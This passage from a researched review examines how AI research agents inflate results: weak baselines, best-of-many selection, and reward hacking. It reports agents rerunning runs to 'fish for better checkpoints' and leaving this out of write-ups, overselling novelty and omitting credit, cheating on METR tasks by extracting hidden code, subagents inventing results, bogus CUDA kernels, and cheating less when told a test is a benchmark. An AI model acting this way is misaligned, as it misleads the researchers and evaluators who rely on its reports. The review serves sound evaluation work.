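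Yamada and colleagues point out that workshops typically accept 60–80% of submissions, compared with 20–30% at leading machine-learning conferences, but they do not give the rate for this workshop. They judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main programme of a top conference.

People also decided which papers the reviewers saw. The system produced about 20 ideas on the workshop's theme, then about 20 more after the team asked for practical applications. The team picked three ideas, ran the whole system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. Nobody edited the text, code or results.

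This selection makes it hard to infer a success rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system wrote five manuscripts per idea, that each had a 5% chance of being good enough, and that the team always recognised a good one. The chance of at least one acceptance would then be

> $1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 54\%$

One success in three submissions could come from a system that fails 19 times out of 20. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could produce a successful paper, not how often it would.

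The accepted paper reported a negative result. It tested whether penalizing abrupt changes in how a neural network represents successive symbols would help the network better handle new combinations of familiar parts. On artificial arithmetic problems, the penalty did not help and sometimes made performance worse. The paper's acceptance therefore shows that the system could write up such a result convincingly, but not that it can establish an improvement over a strong baseline.

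One reviewer praised the paper for defining "a good baseline". But when Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data. The reviewers' objections, as Yamada and colleagues report them, do not mention this overlap. The paper also described the penalty misleadingly. Readers could easily think it applied to the network's hidden state (its running memory of the sequence), but the code applied it to the embeddings (the numbers that represent each input symbol). The reviewer who praised the baseline, whose stated confidence was 4 out of 5, described a penalty on the hidden state and so was assessing an experiment that the system had not run.

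Overlapping data can hide a gain as well as create one. Suppose that 57% of the test examples also appear in the training data, that both networks have memorised those, and that the penalty raises accuracy on the remaining examples from 40% to 50%. The measured gain would be

> $0.43 \times 10 = 4.3$ points

More than half of a real improvement would have disappeared. The paper's negative conclusion may still be correct, but this test is weaker evidence for it than the reviewers could have known.

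Some errors were visible in the paper itself. One caption gave an incorrect interpretation of a validation loss chart. In another chart, a network with attention, a mechanism for focusing on the relevant parts of the input, clearly outperformed the plain network, which contradicted the text. Yamada and colleagues also questioned the attention network's reported accuracy of 100%, which dropped significantly when they made the task harder.

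### Borrowed ideas

For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), 13 experts assessed ten papers by the first AI Scientist and 40 research proposals written with a different scaffold. Reviewers usually ask whether a paper seems new, but these experts were told to assume that the AI had copied each idea and to find the source.

The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant much of it came from two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors to check every score of 4 or 5. These authors confirmed 12 cases (24%), and the total is 18 (36%) if cases where no author could be reached are included. Three of the ten AI Scientist papers were among the confirmed cases, which is further evidence that the system's novelty checks were too lenient.

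One of the three was *DualDiff*, a paper about diffusion models. It combined the outputs of two networks using learned weights. An earlier paper, *Switch Diffusion Transformer*, already had the same weighting mechanism and a close equivalent of *DualDiff*'s "diversity loss". The AI Scientist searches the literature for references in up to 20 rounds, but it never cited *Switch Diffusion Transformer*.

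An uncited source may also be the very baseline that the paper needed. Suppose that a simple baseline scores 70%, an existing method scores 76%, and an agent reinvents that method under a new name. If the agent compares it only with the simple baseline, the result is

> reported gain of 6 = true gain of 0 + baseline shortfall of 6

Even experts can miss a borrowed idea if they are not looking for one. One proposal in the study came from an earlier experiment, in which experts rated ideas for novelty and did not notice that this one was borrowed from an existing paper. The proposal described a "resonance graph" where that paper had a weighted adjacency matrix, and each step of its method had a counterpart there.

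The instructions encouraged suspicion, which could have led the experts to see copying where there was none. Gupta and Pruthi's published scores imply that the source authors rejected six of the 18 accusations they ruled on, so checking with them mattered. The study had no human-written documents for comparison, so it cannot show that AI systems borrow more than people do. It shows only that a substantial share of the AI-written documents had unacknowledged sources.

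Automated checks caught far less. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 published papers, then tested whether language models could detect the copying. When shown a disguised proposal beside its source, the models recognised the copying in about 89% of cases. When they had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, the database that the AI Scientist uses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 51% and GPT-4o caught 69%. The main difficulty was therefore finding the source. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none of the 36 proposals tested on it.

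### Ratings before and after the experiments

The experts who missed the copied proposal had rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones. The researchers who ran that experiment later tested how well the ideas worked in practice. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea without knowing whether a person or a language model had written it. Each spent an average of 103 hours and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then scored the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

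The table shows the average scores out of 10 before and after the experiments:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower, but that difference is not statistically significant when each of the 43 projects counts once. This is good evidence that the first ratings overstated the quality of the AI ideas, and weaker evidence that the AI ideas were worse than the human ones.

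People did the work in both groups, so an agent's coding errors cannot explain the difference. Much of the difference appears to come from what reviewers could judge at each stage. Before the experiments, they often assumed that a method would work and almost never considered missing baselines. Afterwards, one reviewer complained that an AI-generated method was "only compared with the simplest baselines". Another noted that a method barely improved on a basic prompt asking for empathy, which nobody could have known from the proposal.

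The researchers who ran the experiments could strengthen the baselines in the original plan, but they seldom did. Si and colleagues count four baseline changes among the 24 AI ideas and six among the 19 human ones. So a weak comparison in the plan could remain even when an experienced person ran the experiment.

This matters for AI scientist systems because they choose their ideas before running any experiments. In the study, scores given before the experiments mostly correlated only weakly with later scores. For AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. However, all the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer models or other kinds of research might give different results.

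### Two unpublished questions

Someone who has already studied a question is well placed to spot a poor experiment on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used such readers for what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, then had the original authors review the agent's papers as conference submissions.

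They chose this method partly because they distrust peer review as a measure. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. For each question it had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and separate GPU credit. The original authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the other 1 ("Strong Reject"). They were impressed by the literature reviews and found the initial hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. The agent solved nearly all the engineering problems itself.

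The paper that scored 1 was about models that make predictions from tables of data. Their accuracy can fall when new data differ from the examples they were given, and the agent had to design a way to detect this. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

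The agent did claim one success: a simpler alarm that beat two existing methods, Detectron and D3M. Nguyen's review shows how much of that gain a knowledgeable reader could question:

- The agent wrote its own version of D3M, although the original code was public. Nguyen asked for a check against the original. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the gain was baseline shortfall.
- The comparison used artificial changes to the data. On real changes, the new alarm's AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, fell from 0.76 to 0.60, and the agent did not test the two rivals there.
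- The alarm was not new. Depending on which of two conflicting descriptions in the paper was correct, it was either an existing method or part of another one. Nguyen thought the fuller version of that other method would beat it.

The paper that scored 2 examined whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled through changes to its weights. The agent compared this approach with activation steering, which changes the signals inside a model while it runs. After a critical automated review, the agent gave a rival steering method the same training budget as its own, and the paper's main claim no longer held. The earlier advantage had probably come from an unequal comparison. The agent deserves credit for testing this and reporting the result.

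David Africa, who co-wrote the original study, still found the design hard to justify. The agent had picked five traits by hand, and the results did not hold up when it expanded the list to ten. It measured each trait mainly by counting words typical of that trait. A model trained on formal text will use formal words, so a high score may show only that the model copied the vocabulary. Africa also wanted a control trained on ordinary instructions, because without one the paper could not separate the effect of training on a trait from the effect of any extra training. He wrote that the results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices".

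### Criticism without repair

The agent had received much of this criticism before the experts raised it. It could send drafts to a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished PDF, and to three outside reviewing tools. Over about fifteen rounds, its own reviewer never recommended acceptance. In the final rounds, that reviewer called the traits "hand-picked", noted that the agent had reimplemented the rival methods itself, and objected that the failure of six signals could not rule out all others.

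The agent mostly responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. A caveat that the baseline may be weak makes a paper more honest, but the reader still does not know how weak it is. Running the public D3M code would have helped to answer that. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agent failed to set priorities because the serious objections appeared in long lists alongside minor ones. The agent also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts. Zhang and colleagues used the same tool for their manuscript-only scores.

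Both runs ended with less than half of the model credit spent, so lack of money was not the reason. In the run on data tables, the agent had rejected all six of its main approaches within 14 hours, usually after small tests on artificial data, and never tried a new one.

Kirgis and colleagues looked for reward hacking, which they define as deceiving the reviewer into giving a high score to an attractive but unsupported result. They read the agent's code and the records of its model calls and found no significant case. The agent tended to start with attractive claims and drop them when the evidence was poor. In five instances, subagents (copies of itself that it had given work to) invented or misrepresented results, but the main agent caught all five before the final draft.

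This seems to conflict with Africa's complaint about post-hoc choices. But he was judging the paper, where arbitrary choices with no stated reason look much the same as choices made to improve a result. The logs are better evidence of what the agent did. The finding still depends on how reward hacking is defined, since some of the collaborators thought that settling early for a negative result was similar to it.

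To see whether the model or the scaffold caused the problems, the team repeated the question about data tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left for larger experiments or writing. It found and used a real dataset in which the data changed from one setting to another, an improvement on the artificial changes in the first run. It also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues judged that it had made no new contribution. The original authors did not score this paper, so there is no third expert rating.

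The reviewers co-wrote the evaluation, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had their own answers to the same questions. In a side note, Africa remarked that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI automating its own development, and say they would like to include people who disagree with them in future teams. These concerns and the sample of two papers are good reasons to treat the exact scores with caution. They matter less for specific objections, such as the missing check against D3M's public code, because other experts can verify them.

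### Automated reviewers

Expert reviews are slow, so developers often use language models instead. Sakana AI reports that its Automated Reviewer, which combines five separate reviews into one decision, predicts conference decisions with a balanced accuracy of 69%, comparable to that of human reviewers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects, so guessing would give 50%.

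An automated reviewer with this accuracy would still accept many weak papers. Suppose a conference accepts 250 of 1,000 submissions, and the reviewer agrees with the conference on 69% of the accepted papers and 69% of the rejected ones. The reviewer would accept about 173 of the 250 accepted papers and about 233 of the 750 rejected ones. Fewer than half of the papers it accepted would be papers the conference had also accepted.

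The figure is also a poor test for this purpose because it measures agreement with people's decisions about conference submissions. If those people missed an untuned baseline, a reviewer that reproduced their decision would count as correct.

Agreement among automated reviewers can also be misleading. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, had three language models score 75 papers from five systems on a scale of 1 to 5. Fifteen papers came from FARS, a commercial system, and the other 60 came from CycleResearcher, Data-to-Paper and both versions of the AI Scientist. The FARS papers averaged 2.1 to 2.5, depending on the reviewer. Gemini and Claude gave nearly all the other papers the minimum score of 1, while GPT-5.4 gave most of them a 2.

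The strong correlation between Gemini's and Claude's rankings, 0.907, comes almost entirely from both models placing FARS above everything else. Ravideshik and Kejriwal treat it as evidence that automated review is reliable, but among the 15 FARS papers alone, the rank correlation calculated from the published scores is only about 0.17. Across all 75 papers, GPT-5.4's correlation with each of the other two models was only about 0.32. No human expert scored the papers, so it is unclear which model was right.

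The comparison between systems is weak evidence of how they would compare with the same underlying model and new questions. The four rivals all used GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, and worked on proposals that FARS had generated and already turned into papers. For both versions of the AI Scientist, another language model merged three papers into one before the review. These conditions may partly explain the rivals' low scores.

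*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier research which found that reviews by language models focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviews do. A language model reviewer could therefore easily approve a sound experiment based on a borrowed idea.

A better model would not remove the main limit of manuscript-only review. Imagine two projects that produce exactly the same paper, including the sentence "we tuned all methods equally". In one project the sentence is true, and in the other the agent left the baseline at its default settings. If $m$ is the manuscript, the odds that the baseline is untuned are

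> $\dfrac{P(\text{untuned} \mid m)}{P(\text{tuned} \mid m)} = \dfrac{P(m \mid \text{untuned})}{P(m \mid \text{tuned})} \times \dfrac{P(\text{untuned})}{P(\text{tuned})}$

When agents are equally likely to write $m$ whether or not the baselines were tuned, the first fraction on the right is 1, and reading the paper should not change the reviewer's estimate. If 40% of such projects have untuned baselines, the reviewer should still put the chance that this one does at 40%.

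Papers often contain clues that a comparison is unfair. The range of settings tried for each method may be missing, or an expert may know that the baseline normally scores several points higher on that dataset. Nguyen could question the D3M comparison because the paper disclosed the reimplementation and he knew that the original code was public. If the agent hadn't mentioned the reimplementation, he would have needed the agent's code to discover it. The drop in ResearchArena's scores once reviewers had the files fits this need for code, although the reviewers changed at the same time.

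## Agents that are scored on beating a baseline

Most of the agents described so far had to write a convincing paper. Others only have to beat an existing method on a numerical measure, such as a test score or a program's speed. The pressure to optimize that measure is explicit, and an evaluator can often rerun the winning entry to see how much of the gain is real.

### Where the pressure acts

Optimization pressure can act while developers train the model, while the agent works, and after it has finished.

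In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If exploiting a flaw in the test raises the reward, training can teach the model to exploit it, and the model may then do the same in other tasks.

Selection can also happen in the scaffold, without changing the model. The agent tries several versions of a method and keeps the one with the highest score, as both systems did in the controlled test by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah. This can inflate a result even when the agent ran every attempt honestly.

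People add to the pressure to beat a baseline when they choose which outputs to publish. Readers can't see this choice in a published paper's logs, because the rejected papers are logged separately.

These choices compound. If an agent reports the best of ten runs, and its developers publish the best of five such papers on the same method, the published score is the best of 50 runs, but the paper's logs contain only ten.

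### How much the best of several runs adds

Suppose a new method is no better than the baseline, and both methods' scores across seeds follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The agent runs the new method $n$ times and reports the best score, but runs the baseline only once.

Let $\Phi(z)$ be the chance that one run lands less than $z$ standard deviations above the average. The chance that all $n$ runs do so is $\Phi(z)^n$. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the best run, $n\varphi(z)\Phi(z)^{n-1}$, where $\varphi$ is the density of a single run. On average, then, the best run is $e_n$ standard deviations above $\mu$, where

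> $e_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, n \, \varphi(z) \, \Phi(z)^{n-1} \, dz$

The single baseline run scores $\mu$ on average, so the expected reported gain is $e_n s$. All of it is selection bonus. The last column assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 points:

| Runs of the new method | Expected bonus | Bonus if $s$ = 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 $s$ | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 $s$ | 0.77 |
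| 50 | 2.25 $s$ | 1.12 |

Ten runs therefore produce an average gain of 0.77 points without any real improvement. Forty more runs add only about 0.35 points.

If the baseline also gets ten runs and keeps its best, both scores rise by 0.77 points on average and the expected difference is zero. If the baseline gets only five runs, the new method keeps an expected advantage of 0.19 points.

Comparing the best runs of two methods is not quite fair, even with equal numbers of runs, when one method's scores vary more. If both methods have the same average score but the standard deviation is 0.8 points for the new method and 0.5 for the baseline, the best of ten runs each would still favour the new method by an expected 0.46 points. Comparing the averages of all the runs avoids this problem, as does rerunning the winner with fresh seeds.

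When there are several datasets, the bonus also depends on how the agent selects runs. Suppose there are four datasets, with independent luck on each. A run's average over the four has a standard deviation of 0.25 points, so choosing the run with the best average adds 0.38 points to that average. Choosing the best run separately for each dataset adds 0.77 points to every score, and therefore to the average.

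Benchmark rules sometimes inflate agents' scores. *InnoGym* (2025), which measures how far agents improve on known solutions, reports the best of three runs. The best run is expected to score about 0.85 standard deviations above the agent's average. This matters little when comparing agents whose scores vary by similar amounts, because every agent gets three runs. But it can exaggerate an agent's gain over a known solution, unless that solution was also the best of several attempts.

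### InnovationEval

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) described agents that created such a bonus for themselves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had built InnovationEval, a test of whether an agent can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the agent's model has never seen.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of GPU time, but no internet access, to invent a new way of training a language model after its initial training. Their methods had to beat a strong existing baseline, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

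When the agents struggled to make progress, both reran nearly identical training runs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues add that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset, which preserves the full bonus regardless of the number of datasets.

The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the trained model). In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol did not mention its own at all.

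Owen and Bye say this is likely reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. They don't settle how much it reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

Little of the improvement remained after correction. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye excluded the gains from reruns and compared the methods at similar elapsed times, Sol's share fell to 15%.

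That fall reflects both corrections, so it does not show how much selection alone contributed. The remaining gain also seems to have come from earlier methods Sol had access to, rather than anything new.

In both write-ups, the models oversold the novelty of their methods. They described in detail mechanisms that had little effect on the score, and they barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their own reasoning showed that they had built on it. Owen and Bye judge that neither write-up was directly untrue, so both could have passed a check of the printed numbers against the logs.

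Epoch AI later gave the task to newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account of the method, although it had searched the supplied code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments gave negative results. The change it presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score.

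In a separate test, Fable 5 received the text of the original paper, but none of its attempts matched the published result. A lack of ideas therefore cannot be the only obstacle.

InnovationEval has so far used only one human technique and a few models, so it provides little evidence about how often agents select results in this way. Owen and Bye also had to judge which changes belonged to the method and which were reruns. But the selection is unusually well documented, since the evidence includes the runs, the agents' reasoning and their final claims.

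### The AI CUDA Engineer

Selection can also favour entries that circumvent the test. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which writes CUDA kernels, small programs that perform calculations on Nvidia's graphics processors. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the claim that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library.

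*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searched for fast kernels. Language models first translated a PyTorch program into a kernel. The scaffold checked that the kernel gave the same answers as the original program, measured its speed and prompted the models for improved versions. Each prompt could include up to five kernels that had passed the check, sorted from slowest to fastest so that the models could learn from the progression. An archive of successful kernels supplied examples for other tasks.

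This process works only if the check is reliable. If an invalid kernel passes and appears very fast, the scaffold can present it as the best example to follow, and the archive can then spread the same trick to new tasks. This can happen without training the model on the score, although several of the models may already have learned to exploit tests in their original training.

According to Import AI, a Twitter user soon examined some of the kernels, and some turned out to be bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. In an update to Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana AI said the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark. The company said it had closed many of the loopholes and was revising the paper and its results, and it apologised to readers for the oversight.

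The invalid kernels made the reported gain wrong, because the measured times were for programs that did not do the required work. Claims about the highest speed-up are especially vulnerable to this error, because one bogus speed-up of 100 times barely changes the median over 250 tasks but determines the maximum.

### Which PyTorch to beat

Even a valid kernel can appear faster or slower depending on which PyTorch baseline it is compared with. Lange and colleagues compared their kernels with ordinary PyTorch and with torch.compile, a PyTorch tool that automatically optimizes a program. They used KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks in three levels. A speed-up of 1 means equal speed, and less than 1 means the new kernel was slower.

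| Tasks | Median speed-up over ordinary PyTorch | Median speed-up over torch.compile | At least as fast as ordinary PyTorch | At least as fast as torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.13 | 2.53 | 63 | 69 |
| Short combinations | 1.54 | 1.45 | 93 | 61 |
| Whole networks | 1.29 | 0.92 | 30 | 19 |
| All 250 | 1.34 | 1.49 | 186 | 149 |

These figures predate the correction, so they may include invalid kernels, but they still show how much the choice of baseline matters. On whole neural networks, the median kernel was 29% faster than ordinary PyTorch but 8% slower than the compiled version.

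Speed-ups are ratios, so the parts of the gain multiply. Suppose that ordinary PyTorch takes 10 milliseconds, the compiled version takes 7 and the new kernel takes 8. A comparison with ordinary PyTorch gives

> reported speed-up of 1.25 = true speed-up of 0.875 × baseline shortfall of 1.43

The new kernel looks 25% faster, although a better program was already available. However, Lange and colleagues note that torch.compile can be worse than ordinary PyTorch on simple operations, which fits the figures in the first row. The fairest baseline for each task is whichever of the two is faster.

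A baseline can be weak if the original program is wasteful. One of the tasks with a claimed speed-up of at least 50 times was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, a square table of numbers with zeros everywhere except on the diagonal. If the original program builds the whole matrix and multiplies it by another $N \times N$ matrix, it performs about $N^3$ multiplications, nearly all of them by zero. Scaling each row directly gives the same answer with $N^2$ multiplications. A programmer could make that change in PyTorch without writing a new kernel, so much of the speed-up could come from the weak baseline.

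The headline figure also depended on which tasks it covered. Lange and colleagues highlighted a median speed-up of 1.52 for the 186 kernels that at least matched ordinary PyTorch, but the median over all 250 tasks was 1.34. Dropping the slower kernels would create an apparent gain even if there were none. If every kernel were exactly as fast as its baseline, timing noise would put about half of the measured speed-ups above 1, and the median of that half would be above 1.

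KernelBench's developers have since tightened their tests. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common forms of reward hacking and adds a guideline for checking whether a claimed speed-up makes sense. In one form, the model writes no CUDA code and calls PyTorch's existing operations instead. The benchmark then compares the baseline with nearly identical code, so a small difference in speed may be only noise.

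### Fresh tests and many reruns

Evaluators can detect much of this inflation by testing the final entry on something the agent could not optimize. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses this design for GPU kernels and other algorithms, with three models and five agent set-ups. The agents improve their code against one set of measurements, and the researchers also evaluate it on held-back real tasks. If the score rises on the visible measurements but not on the held-back tasks, the improvement was not real.

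For results that vary by chance, repetition is the simpler remedy. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. The evaluators ran each finished program 200 times. If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, the uncertainty in the average is

> $s / \sqrt{200} \approx 0.07s$

Choosing a program because of one lucky run therefore gains almost nothing in the final score.

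Reruns do not show where a real gain came from. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started from airbench, an earlier record-holding program, and improved on it. But most of their gains came from cutting its training schedule, which was longer than necessary, from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75.

Shortening the schedule was a legitimate way to win a speed contest, but in a research paper it would count as tuning the baseline. If an agent combined the shorter schedule with a new method and compared the result with the original airbench, the new method could get credit for removing the padding. For a fair comparison, the baseline would need the shorter schedule too.

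### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

When a model cheats often, even its measured ability depends on a rule the evaluator chooses. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, had this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models later used in InnovationEval. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to finish it.

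METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model that METR had tested with the same scaffold. The estimate changed enormously with the way METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
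|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, as an invented example, that Sol attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the evaluator leaves out the tasks it cheated on, and 60% if cheating counts as success. The first two figures are below 50% and the third is above it, so the model appears able to handle tasks of that length only if cheating counts as success.

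None of the three rules can establish whether a model that cheated would have completed the task honestly. Leaving out these attempts also left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust, and it adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

METR conducted the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. OpenAI has acknowledged similar behaviour in its system card for GPT-5.6, which, as quoted by R&D World, refers to "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

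METR's tasks were software problems with automatic scoring, so its results do not measure how often Sol's papers make false comparisons. In the *Into the Unknown* audit, none of Sol's 15 submissions had misreported baseline results or misleading comparisons, although nine failed the integrity check for other reasons. A model that often cheats on scored tasks can therefore still report its baselines accurately in papers. The two studies used different tasks, instructions and checks, so they don't show why their results differed.

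### Agents trained by reward

A more direct test of training pressure compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning. *Kevin* (2025) makes this comparison for GPU kernels. Its developers trained QwQ-32B, an existing language model, on 180 KernelBench tasks, rewarding kernels that were correct and fast. The share of correct kernels rose from 56% to 82%, and their average speed also improved.

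The developers also found that reward hacking was "prevalent". For instance, the model could copy the reference program instead of writing a kernel. They examined these failures and introduced strict rules to catch them.

The gain in correctness is good evidence that the training improved the model's ability, but it does not measure whether the training also made the model more inclined to cheat. Measuring that would require counting attempts to cheat before and after training. The new rules complicate such a count because they remove the reward for the tricks they catch. A lower rate after training could mean that the model had stopped cheating or that it had found a trick the rules missed.

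Training can also reward an agent for reproducing a comparison instead of winning it. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), from Inherent Laboratories, describes Faraday, an agent trained on 310 tasks drawn from 100 published papers. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one figure removed and must recreate that figure by running real experiments. An automated judge that can see the original figure grades the attempt against criteria written for that task.

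This should discourage agents from weakening a baseline. If the missing figure compares a new method with an older one, an agent that weakens the older method should lose marks because its plot will look less like the original. But any faults in the published paper carry over to the reward. An agent that fixes a badly tuned baseline could also lose marks, because the gap between the methods would be smaller than in the original figure.

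An agent might also guess the figure from the text and draw it without running any experiments, which is presumably why the task requires real ones. To enforce this, the judge would have to check the code and logs as well as the plot.

Comparisons between released models are a poor substitute for before-and-after tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports early results from a benchmark whose tasks offer tempting shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. These models may differ in their original data, design and several stages of training, so the lower rate cannot be attributed to any one change.

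Fable 5.2 may also have cheated less partly because it recognised that it was being tested. In one task, it cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt included a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

Fable 5.2 also described some of its solutions falsely, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code. On a separate task that rewarded faster programs, it moved an unusual amount of work outside the timed section. peralice did this research in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but it gives a reason not to assume that a model that rarely cheats on obvious traps will also make fair comparisons.

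Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method that could help to separate these causes. It measures which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. For a research agent, the trait could be a tendency to rerun its own new method more often than the baseline, measured repeatedly during training.

Such a study would still need to include paper writing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that many evaluations of agents cover only narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. In those tasks, the evaluator chooses the baseline and decides what counts as a gain. An agent writing a paper makes both decisions itself, so it has more ways to make a comparison unfair, but it may have no score to maximize. A habit learned from training on a fixed score might persist in paper writing, weaken,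 or take another form. Measuring this would require giving the same research problems to one model before and after that training.

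## Which flaws come from inability and which from optimization

Nobody appears to have run that experiment on agents that write papers, so the causes of their unfair comparisons are still a matter of inference. There are four main candidates:

- **Inability.** The agent cannot do the work properly. It may fail to implement a baseline, find the right competitor or keep track of which run produced which number.
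- **Imitation.** The agent could do the work but repeats habits from the papers and code it learned from, such as comparing with the same old method as everyone else.
- **Selection inside the system.** The scaffold or the agent chooses among runs, metrics or drafts after seeing their scores.
- **Reward in training.** Reinforcement learning, or training on human ratings, has made the model more likely to do whatever scores well, including things that only look like success.

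Selection and reward are both forms of optimization pressure, and they can combine if training teaches a model to do its own selecting.

Each cause has at least one consequence that the others lack. If an agent can't build a good baseline, it should fail even when that is its only task. If it is imitating published papers, its baselines should be weak mostly where theirs are. If a gain comes from selecting the best of many attempts, it should grow with the number of attempts and disappear when someone reruns the winner on fresh data. If the reward used in training is responsible, the same model should behave differently before and after training, and its errors should favor whatever the reward measured. For example, a model rewarded for finding no effect would exaggerate its null results.

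Direct tests of these predictions are rare, but five rougher questions have some evidence behind them. The table gives the answer to expect if each cause acted alone:

| Question | Inability | Imitation | Selection | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent do it properly when asked? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does more compute help? | Only if time or hardware was short | No | No, if it pays for more attempts | No |
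| Do models differ under the same scaffold? | Yes, by ability | Little | Little, if the scaffold selects | Yes, by training |
| Do errors favour the new method? | No | Yes, if they do in published papers | Yes | Yes, if training rewarded wins |
| Does the agent show awareness of the flaw? | No | Not necessarily | Only if the agent does the selecting | Often |

### Building a baseline on request

*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether a language model can build a good baseline when that is its only task. It used 36 prediction tasks from articles in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each article introduced a deep-learning method, for example to predict how well a compound dissolves or how strongly a drug binds to a protein.

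For each task, Claude Opus 5 received the training data and wrote one program, which it could run once. The program had 30 minutes on four processors, with no GPU, internet access or pretrained models. The prompt asked only for "a reasonable baseline model". Ellington and colleagues repeated every task five times and scored each result by how much of the published method's advantage it recovered:

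> strength = (baseline − trivial predictor) / (published method − trivial predictor)

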